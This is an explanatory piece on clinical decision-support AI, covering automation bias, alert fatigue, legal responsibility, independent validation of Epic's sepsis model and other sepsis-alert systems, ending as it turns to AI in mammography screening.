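# Clinicians working with AI: attention, error and responsibility

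## How patient data becomes a recommendation, and who answers for it

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that uses a patient's data to produce something a clinician would otherwise work out or write, such as a warning that the patient is getting worse, a mark on an X-ray, a list of possible diagnoses or a draft of the visit note. Most of it is clinical decision support, an older term for software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or advice and leaves the decision to them. A few products are autonomous systems, whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. The organisation that makes a system is its developer, and the hospital, clinic or health system that puts it to use is its deployer.

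Electrocardiographs, the machines that trace the heart's electrical activity, have printed a computer's diagnosis alongside the tracing for decades. By the mid-1990s, researchers were testing how a wrong printout affects the doctor who reads it. Their concern still applies, because giving clinicians an accurate program does not guarantee that they will diagnose accurately. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. This is one trial, on written cases, with a model that is now old, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the doctors who could consult the model scored much closer to the unaided doctors than to the model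 alone.

### From the bedside to the order

A hypothetical seventy-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery on a ward where software estimates every patient's risk of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. His data pass through eight steps before anyone treats him for sepsis.

The first step is measurement. A nurse takes his temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and a doctor may order a blood test. The clinical staff control this step, within the limits of the devices and staffing that the deployer provides. A loose finger probe gives a false oxygen reading, and on a bad night staff may not take the two o'clock observations at all. Doctors also order some tests mainly when they already suspect something, so the existence of a result is itself a sign of that suspicion. A model can therefore look accurate partly because its output reflects what the staff already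 suspected.

Staff then type the values into the electronic record, but the deployer and the record's vendor decide what the form accepts and which drug names appear next to each other in a menu. Values that a nurse enters at the end of a shift reach the model hours late. A wrong entry can also persist through later steps, as in an incident described in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*. A pharmacy staff member accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the order-entry system instead of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. A nurse later noticed that the dispensing cabinet's display disagreed with a handwritten entry on the medication record, and trusted the display.

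Extraction is probably the step clinicians know least about. The deployer's IT staff, usually with the vendor, run a scheduled program that copies selected fields from the record into the model's input. If the laboratory renames a test or changes its unit, the field may come up empty or wrong. Some models then substitute a typical value and compute a score anyway, and the ward sees a score that looks like any other. Other facts never enter the record. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in a review of complacency about decision support, give the example of a patient who cannot walk on level ground and whom a discharge algorithm clears to go home for physiotherapy. The recommendation may be entirely valid on the available data, but he lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to the bedroom.

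The model then produces a score. The developer controls this step because it chose the training data, the labels and the definition of a positive case. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* raises the possibility that over-reliance starts here, when people label training images with an algorithm's help. After launch, patients and treatments change while the model may stay the same. A doctor can recognise a score that clearly contradicts a patient's condition, but a slow loss of calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, shows only across many patients. Sánchez examined a sepsis model that performed poorly in external testing, and routine use had not revealed the problem.

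Before a score can trigger an alarm, someone has to set a threshold. The deployer normally does this, sometimes just by keeping the developer's default. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but usually lowers the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. The doctor on the ward rarely has a say in the threshold. If the display shows only alarms, the doctor can't use it to distinguish a patient just below the threshold from one at no risk.

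The developer designs the display, and the deployer configures it as a pop-up, a coloured cell in a list or a phone message. This step fails if the right person never looks at the display. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, an interview study, one clinician imagined being off sick for a few days while a risk flag sat in the record and nobody acted on it.

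The clinician then accepts the alarm, dismisses it or checks it. The time and effort needed to check a machine's output independently is called the verification cost. For our patient, checking means walking to the bed and looking at the chart again, which is easy to do once but hard to do twenty times a shift. The last step is action, such as giving antibiotics or transferring the patient to intensive care. The clinician orders it, other staff carry it out, and the deployer determines whether there is a bed. At this step, errors can physically affect the patient. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiogram software that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Action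 also makes it harder to judge later whether the alarm was right. If early antibiotics stop an infection, the alarm that prompted them will look false in the record.

So clinicians have real control at the start and end of this process and very little in the middle, though a clinician still signs the order.

### From doing the work to checking it

A brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician's job as changing from decision-maker to "AI reviewer". The clinician accepts, rejects or revises a diagnosis or message instead of producing it from scratch, and becomes the "final filter". The brief adds that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

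*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants by a psychologist at University College London, describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

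Watching is something people do badly. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened on the display. An alarm can do the watching for them, but then who notices when the alarm stops working? Making operators keep a log does not solve it either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (Anyone who has clicked "reviewed" on a long screen of results will recognise this.)

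Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without use. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires above-average skill, but by then their skill is likely to be below average. They also lack the up-to-date understanding of the process that comes from controlling it. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A doctor whose first information about a patient is a risk score has had no similar preparation. The first people to supervise an automated plant were former manual operators who could still draw on their old skills, but their successors would not have those skills.

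Bainbridge argues that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, then no person can verify in real time that it is deciding correctly. The human monitor can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, using the same judgement the computer was brought in to improve on, and so "has been given an impossible task". Checking also adds work. She reports a study in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

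Some of this applies less strongly in hospitals than in process plants. A radiologist has the same image as the software and can read it again, and a nurse can go and look at the patient. "Impossible task" seems to me too strong for those cases but about right for a risk score that combines a hundred variables, because the clinician has nothing to re-read.

How much checking a tool needs depends on which part of the work it has taken over. A chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do. The standard way of dividing up automation comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). An older scale had ten levels along a single line, but this model separates four functions: acquiring information,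 analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The sepsis software on our ward is highly automatic in the first two, makes a suggestion in the third and does nothing in the fourth. An ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note, automates much of the acquiring and, because it selects what to write down, some of the analysis. The phrase "human in the loop" is therefore too vague to be of much use unless it is clear which of the four functions the human still performs.

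A tool's stated level can also differ from its level in use. Janhonen and colleagues distinguish decision support from what they call decision substitution. Clinicians may be using a product sold as support, but they will tend to adopt its output with little or no assessment of their own if nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable clinical time and the clinic's workload favors working quickly.

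### Bias, complacency and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the alarm for our patient is false and the doctor starts antibiotics without examining him. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when he has sepsis but the doctor lets a rising pulse pass because no alarm has sounded.

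Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that is usually right. It overlaps with automation bias, and omission errors often come from both, but complacency concerns where people direct their attention, while bias concerns how much weight they give an output once they have seen it. Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts, including correct ones, after many that were false or unhelpful. Complacency and alert fatigue are both reactions to a system's track record, although they look like opposite faults, and neither is foolish when the system performs as it usually does.

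Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory and attention. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the US space agency. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers combine the six ratings into one score, and the original version weights each rating by its importance to the task. The score measures how demanding the work felt, so a low score could mean that the tool made the task easier or that the user stopped checking its output. AHRQ likewise observes that hospitals often adopt AI to reduce cognitive load, but that clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

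### What the early clinical studies found

Most later clinical work starts from *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011). They retrieved 13,821 papers and kept 74, from healthcare, aviation and other fields. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the fullest account of the results.

Its best-known finding is that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, based on four pooled healthcare studies (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Participants given the erroneous computer output made the corresponding error on 231 of 427 occasions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) in control groups without it. The increase was therefore about twelve percentage points, on cases that people often got wrong unaided. Three of the studies concerned electrocardiograms. The fourth compared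 nurses' ability to spot errors in computer-generated and handwritten drug orders, which is rather different from following advice. Goddard called the analysis small and indicative, but later citations tend to omit that qualification.

Another group of four studies asked clinicians for an answer before and after they consulted a system. In 6% to 11% of cases, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Automation bias may not explain all of these switches, because some people change their minds whenever they are asked twice, and the studies had no control group to account for this. The same studies also found benefits. In one, clinicians reached the correct diagnosis only after consultation in 12% of cases and abandoned it in 6%, a net gain of six percentage points. In another, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% switched from right to wrong.

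The evidence on causes is patchier. People relied on the system more when they trusted it and less when they were confident in their own judgement. Inexperienced users made more of these errors but also gained most from the help. Workload and time pressure generally increased reliance, though in one study harder trials made people inspect the data more closely. Making the advice less prominent reduced the bias, as did showing a confidence level that updated with each piece of advice. Displays that described the situation did less harm than displays that gave commands. Results for training were mixed. Some studies of image reading found no automation bias. In one, the software's false marks generally differed from the mistakes human readers make, so readers could easily disregard them.

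### When a tool stops helping

These findings fit into a simple piece of arithmetic. Suppose a model errs in a share *e* of cases. Let *R* be the clinician's accuracy when the advice is right and *W* the accuracy when it is wrong. The final accuracy *A* is then

$$A = (1-e)R + eW.$$

The tool helps as long as *A* is higher than *U*, the clinician's accuracy without it. Setting the two equal gives *R* − *e*(*R* − *W*) = *U*, and so the break-even error share is

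$$e^* = \frac{R-U}{R-W}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a doctor is right 80% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. Correct advice therefore raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40, so it takes four correct cases to offset each wrong one, and the tool stops helping when the model's error rate, *e*, reaches 10/50, or 20%. If the model errs in 10% of cases, the doctor's accuracy with it is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the model alone, at 90%.

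The formula is exact, but its inputs are hard to interpret. A model tends to be right on the easy cases, so a high *R* may reflect easy cases as much as good advice, and a fair test needs clinicians' unaided accuracy on the same cases. Goddard reports studies in which complacency errors grew when a system was highly but not perfectly reliable. This means that *W* can fall as *e* falls, so a better model may help less than its error rate suggests. The formula also counts every error equally, though a missed case of sepsis is far worse than an unneeded blood test. Readers often could not apply the formula to the early literature, because few of the healthcare studies stated how often their system was wrong.

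### Who answers for harm

Suppose the laboratory changed a unit of measurement, the data feed dropped our patient's blood result, no alarm sounded, and the ward missed his sepsis until morning. He could bring several kinds of legal claim for compensation, against different people.

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The patient must show that the clinician owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (what a reasonable clinician would have done in the circumstances) and so caused the harm. The dispute here would be whether a reasonable nurse or doctor would have caught the sepsis without an alarm. A hospital can also be negligent in its own right, for instance if nobody tested the feed after the laboratory's change. Under vicarious liability, it is also liable for its employees' negligence at work, even when management did nothing wrong. Product liability is a maker's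 legal responsibility for harm from a defective product. The patient would have to prove a defect, perhaps that the software filled in a missing value when it should have shown a warning, but in many legal systems he would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

Courts have only begun to apply these doctrines to medical AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a medical review and not a legal authority, offers a rule of thumb: the developer is liable when an autonomous tool errs in correct use, and the clinician is liable when an assistive tool errs, because clinicians are "fully capable of independent assessment". Bainbridge disputed that factual claim for complex automation. If clinicians cannot in practice assess the output independently, this reason for holding them liable weakens.

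Legal responsibility is only one kind. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever contributed to the harm, which here includes a laboratory worker who changed a unit for good reasons. Moral responsibility, or blame, depends on what people knew and could have controlled. Professional responsibility is what the profession's rules require of a clinician, and a regulator can restrict her licence even if no patient sues. A person can easily bear one kind of responsibility without another. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an ethics paper, points out that vicarious liability usually spares the individual clinician from paying but not from the professional and personal damage of a lawsuit. It adds that software companies face no equivalent of the professional regulation that weeds out poor clinical practice.

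Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several high-profile accidents with automated systems and their press coverage, and named a pattern in how people assign blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, applied the idea to medical law, where a liability sink is a person who takes the legal blame for a system's failures despite having little control over them.

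Doctors seem to expect to be held responsible for decisions made with AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, one physician said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient then died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Mondaq's *doctors bots and the buck* quotes a statement from Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing legal claims. The statement warns that a clinician who rejects sound AI advice may face an allegation of negligence, and that one who follows bad advice becomes the obvious target for a claim.

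There is still a case for holding the clinician responsible. In two studies Goddard reviewed, people whom the experimenters made accountable for their decisions were more vigilant and showed less automation bias. A third found no effect from imposed accountability, but participants who felt accountable made fewer errors. Accountability can plausibly get a doctor to examine the patient before she acts on an alarm. But it cannot help her find a data-feed fault that no screen shows her, and liability is more likely to prevent such errors from recurring if it falls on the hospital or the developer.

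## Sepsis alarms and alert fatigue

By 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic Systems' electronic health record. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the record, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every fifteen minutes. Karandeep Singh, who led much of the outside research on the model at the University of Michigan, told Piatek (*Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*) that the score is the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours.

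### From the record to the alert

The first version is a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning many measurements into one probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

Each *x* is an item from the record, such as a vital sign or a laboratory result, and each *b* is a fixed weight. Epic set the weights using about 405,000 patient encounters from between 2013 and 2015 at three health systems. One item was whether the patient was on antibiotics, which usually means a doctor already suspects an infection.

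The hospital then sets the alert threshold. Michigan used 6 on its wards, and Singh said many other institutions used 5 or 6. Taken at face value, a score of 6 means a 94% chance that the patient will not develop sepsis in the next six hours, so a hospital using these thresholds should expect many false alarms even if the model works as described.

### The Michigan validation

In 2021, Wong, Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019, and found sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model missed 1,709 of those septic stays (67%) and alerted on 18% of all stays, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US heart and lung institute (NHLBI), which helped fund the work. The model's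 sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was therefore 33%.

The Michigan team also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

Much of the gap comes from what each side counted as sepsis, and when. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that this trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores that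 came after a clinician had intervened.

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports on a later Michigan study of 77,000 hospitalised adults. The model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) puts its accuracy at 87% over the whole stay, but 53%, barely better than guessing, on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, the usual test for infection in the blood. A warning would be most useful in that earlier period.

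The 2021 paper also compared the model with what doctors were already doing. Of the patients the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late. It raised alerts on 18% of stays, or roughly 6,900, so about one alerted stay in 38 involved such a patient.

The number of assessments needed to find one case of sepsis depends on the alerting rule. Singh said that clinicians who responded only to a patient's first alert would need to assess 8 patients to find one with sepsis at some point in the stay. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* cites a figure of 15 from the paper for what sounds like the same rule, but only 8 fits the reported positive predictive value of 12%. If clinicians instead reassessed patients every time the score crossed the threshold, looking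 for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need to make 109 assessments per case.

### Why most alerts are false

If 70 of 1,000 patients (7%) have sepsis, a sensitivity of 33% means the model detects 23 of them and misses 47. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who don't trigger an alert, was about 83%, so the other 17% of those 930 patients, or about 158 people, trigger false alerts. The ward gets about 181 alerts in total, of which 23, or 13%, are correct.

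In general, if *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the positive predictive value is

$$PPV = \frac{p \cdot Se}{p \cdot Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)}.$$

False alarms outnumber true ones because there are thirteen times as many people without sepsis as with it. An alert should raise a nurse's estimate of a patient's risk from 7% to 13%, which is a reason to look at the patient but not much more.

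The obvious remedy is to move the threshold. The middle row of the table below uses the Michigan figures. The other two rows are hypothetical, with values chosen to fit a model of about the same overall accuracy.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (hypothetical) | 60% | 60% | 42 | 372 | 28 | 10% |
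| 6, as at Michigan | 33% | 83% | 23 | 158 | 47 | 13% |
| Higher (hypothetical) | 20% | 92% | 14 | 74 | 56 | 16% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases missed cases. The higher threshold halves the number of alerts, which the nurses would notice, but five in six are still false, and the model now misses 56 of the 70 patients with sepsis.

Epic told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold. It said this would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, but that doctors and nurses on the ward would want a higher threshold. It said each health system has to set its own balance, and that in real-time use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500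 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where the model's use coincided with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality.

Epic is right that a threshold should suit the person who has to respond. The word "hypothetical" is harder to accept, because Michigan used a threshold of 6 in practice, and 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would also have increased the share of cases missed, which was already 67% and is the more serious finding.

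### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, replacing the single formula with a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) lists age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures among the model's inputs. Epic trained the model on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection plus organ dysfunction, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients.

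Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report the largest outside test so far in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally, and ran the old version silently alongside the new. The new version did better at every site and every threshold, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. It still performed fairly well when they counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, where the old version had failed. The median warning time before those first orders ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

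Most alerts are still false. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerted patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within twelve hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the volume substantially but could not make the remaining alerts more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) similarly found about six false alerts for each true one at a threshold of 25.

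The four sites also show how much the base rate of sepsis affects the share of alerts that are correct. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC, 0.92, but only 1.8% of its patients had sepsis, and 20% of its alerts were correct. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, but its sepsis rate was more than three times as high, and 26% of its alerts were correct.

Another limitation is that Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, which excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis at Michigan. This study also did not measure whether the alerts helped patients live longer. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version, and 95 were using the new one.

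### When the patients change

The number of alerts in a hospital can exceed the level it chose as tolerable even when nobody changes the software. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts that the first version of Epic's sepsis model generated in four health systems as COVID-19 arrived. They applied a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

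Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the model's daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which left fewer healthy patients on the wards. Cancellations can't explain all of it, because even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other 400 or so alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, or from the model's errors on a disease that wasn't in its training data (researchers call this dataset shift). The study did not check whether the alerts were correct, so it can't show how much each contributed.

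Nurses at Michigan reported more sepsis alerts than they could handle, and the health system paused the alerts in April 2020. The pause left staff without these warnings during a surge of very sick patients, but it was probably still the right decision because each warning was of so little use.

### Why clinicians stop responding

Most of what researchers know about alert fatigue comes from another kind of alert, the pop-up that warns a prescriber about a drug interaction or an allergy. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many overrides are sensible, for instance when the patient has taken both drugs together for years. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that clinicians are missing problems, though it does show that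 they have learned to expect little from alerts.

Ancker and colleagues investigated what raises the rate. One explanation is overload, in which clinicians receive too many alerts, too few of them informative, and don't have enough attention to sort them. Another is desensitisation, in which clinicians gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The difference matters because redesigning the alert might fix desensitisation but would not reduce overload.

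They examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The data held about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The results for reminders were fairly clear:

- **Number of alerts.** Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting any of them.
- **Repetition.** More than a quarter of reminders were repeats, for the same clinician and the same patient within a year. Each five-point rise in that share went with a 10% drop in acceptance.
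- **Workload.** Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders.
- **Desensitisation.** Only one of six newly launched reminders showed an early peak and then a decline. It was for flu vaccination, and by late in the season many patients had already had the jab.

Clinicians also accepted drug alerts less often when the alerts were repeated, but this is weak evidence of an effect, because they accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall and the rate could barely fall. After clinicians had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode it 99.9% of the times it appeared again for that patient.

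Low relevance is probably the best explanation, but the study tests it only indirectly. The researchers couldn't read more than a million alerts to judge which were useful, so they used repeated alerts as a proxy for useless ones. They cite a more direct test, in which a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts and its pharmacists' override rate fell, but only from 93% to 86%.

The finding on workload deserves less weight, because patients per year is a crude measure and the records didn't cover interruptions or time pressure. A nurse with three deteriorating patients at night may well respond differently from a family doctor with a full diary. Desensitisation also remains possible, since six reminders is a small sample and, in an earlier trial of alerts about recruiting patients to research, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

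Complaints are also a poor measure of the problem. Some participants in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Few complaints on a ward may therefore mean that the alerts are good or that staff no longer read them.

### Systems with better results

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, ran in five hospitals and produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters over two years, about 7 per 100. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, whereas with most systems they respond to between 6% and 45%. TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

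People often overstate the well-known mortality result. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had antibiotics, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points for patients the system marked as high-risk. But every one of these patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones, and doctors may respond fastest to the patients whose sepsis is most typical and easiest to treat. Several of the researchers also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

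COMPOSER, a neural network built at the University of California San Diego, was evaluated with a better but brief comparison. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments, over 705 days before the launch and 145 days after it. Its main result was that in-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%, which is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) below the 11.4% that the researchers' statistical model projected without COMPOSER.

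Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, though, so the observed drop was only 0.8 points. The rest of the effect depends on the projection that deaths would otherwise have gone up. That projection may be right, since it adjusts for season and for how ill the patients were. The fall was also significant at only one of the two sites, and nobody measured the harm from unnecessary antibiotics given to patients without sepsis.

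There are fewer randomised trials. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a review, describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, against about 60% under usual care. The biggest trial is SCREEN, which Arabi and colleagues (2024) ran on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals with about 60,000 patients. Wards switched from hidden to visible alerts in a random order. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

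SCREEN's alert used a bedside score with three items (low blood pressure, fast breathing and altered mental state) rather than machine learning. It went off for about 15% of patients, close to the 18% at Michigan. A crude alert with many false alarms can apparently still save lives, so prediction quality can't be the only difference between the successes and the failures.

The TREWS team held each alert back until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians had said they wanted something they could check. This made the warnings somewhat later but easier to verify. The doctor then had to confirm the alert, dismiss it or pause it until more information came in. The hospital where Henry and colleagues did their interviews had also turned off its old sepsis pop-up.

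In San Diego the alert went to nurses, who have patients' charts open more often than emergency doctors do. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts per month, few enough to check on the patient every time. In more than half of the responses, nurses said they would notify the doctor immediately, and they closed only about 6% of alerts without giving a reason. When a patient's data look unlike anything in the model's training set, the model marks the case "indeterminate" and raises no alarm. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) designed this feature to cut false alarms and describe it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. At Duke University, a rapid response nurse reviews the output of the Sepsis Watch model before anyone contacts the treating team, according to Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence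 to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

These studies don't prove that workflow caused the difference in results, because none of them ran the same model under two workflows. Hospitals that design careful workflows are also likely to be better at treating sepsis in other ways. Mirugwe credits much of TREWS's success to clinicians' part in its design, but concedes that TREWS also differs from Epic's model in its training data, its definition of sepsis and the support it had from its hospitals.

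### Who chose the threshold, and who checked

Epic built the model and recommended a range of thresholds, but it left the final choice to each health system. That is reasonable only if the health system tests the model on its own patients, and many never did. Singh became interested because Michigan had licensed the model and nobody independent had validated it. The 2026 validation shows the risk of borrowing another hospital's threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. The nurse who gets the alert can't test the threshold. She can only complain, as the Michigan nurses did, to someone with the authority to turn the alerts off.

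Regulators may not have checked the model either. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software is not a medical device, so it does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify for this exemption, the software must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines, and must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must also support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

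In guidance from September 2022, the FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly for urgent care. It listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device it regulates. It reasoned that people who have to act fast lack the time to weigh other information and are more prone to automation bias. The agency loosened parts of the guidance in January 2026. For example, it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. It kept time-critical alarms outside the exemption. But the guidance is not binding, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's model before the 2022 version, under what the Michigan researchers called "loose federal regulations".

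The fourth condition also assumes a kind of review that clinicians may not do. TREWS listed the measurements behind each alert and starred the most important ones. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used it, and none fully understood how the model worked. Some wrongly thought it checked each value against a fixed limit, and few had time to explore features like the stars. They didn't think knowing the model's reasoning in a particular case would change their decision, but they valued being able to go and look at the patient.

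## Reading mammograms with AI

Unlike a nurse with a sepsis score, a radiologist can check an AI mark on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) against the image itself. Breast screening is therefore a good place to study whether people catch a machine's mistakes when they can check its output.

### Double reading and where AI fits

Most European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers (2026) describes the Dutch programme in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis from Radboud University. Each radiologist independently rates the images using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that includes "negative" and "highly suggestive of malignancy". The category determines whether the programme recalls the woman to hospital for more tests. If the two radiologists disagree, one of them looks again and may ask a third to decide.

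Reading screening mammograms is repetitive, and almost every image is normal. On a typical day about 30 Dutch radiologists read nearly 270 mammograms each. In 2024 the Dutch programme screened 874,391 women, recalled 2.3% of them and found 6,303 cancers, about 7 per 1,000 screened. Roughly another 2,200 women a year are diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of a negative result. Some of these "interval cancers" were too small to see at the screening or had not yet developed, but others are visible in hindsight. Readers who seldom see a cancer become less inclined to suspect one, which makes cancers easier to miss.

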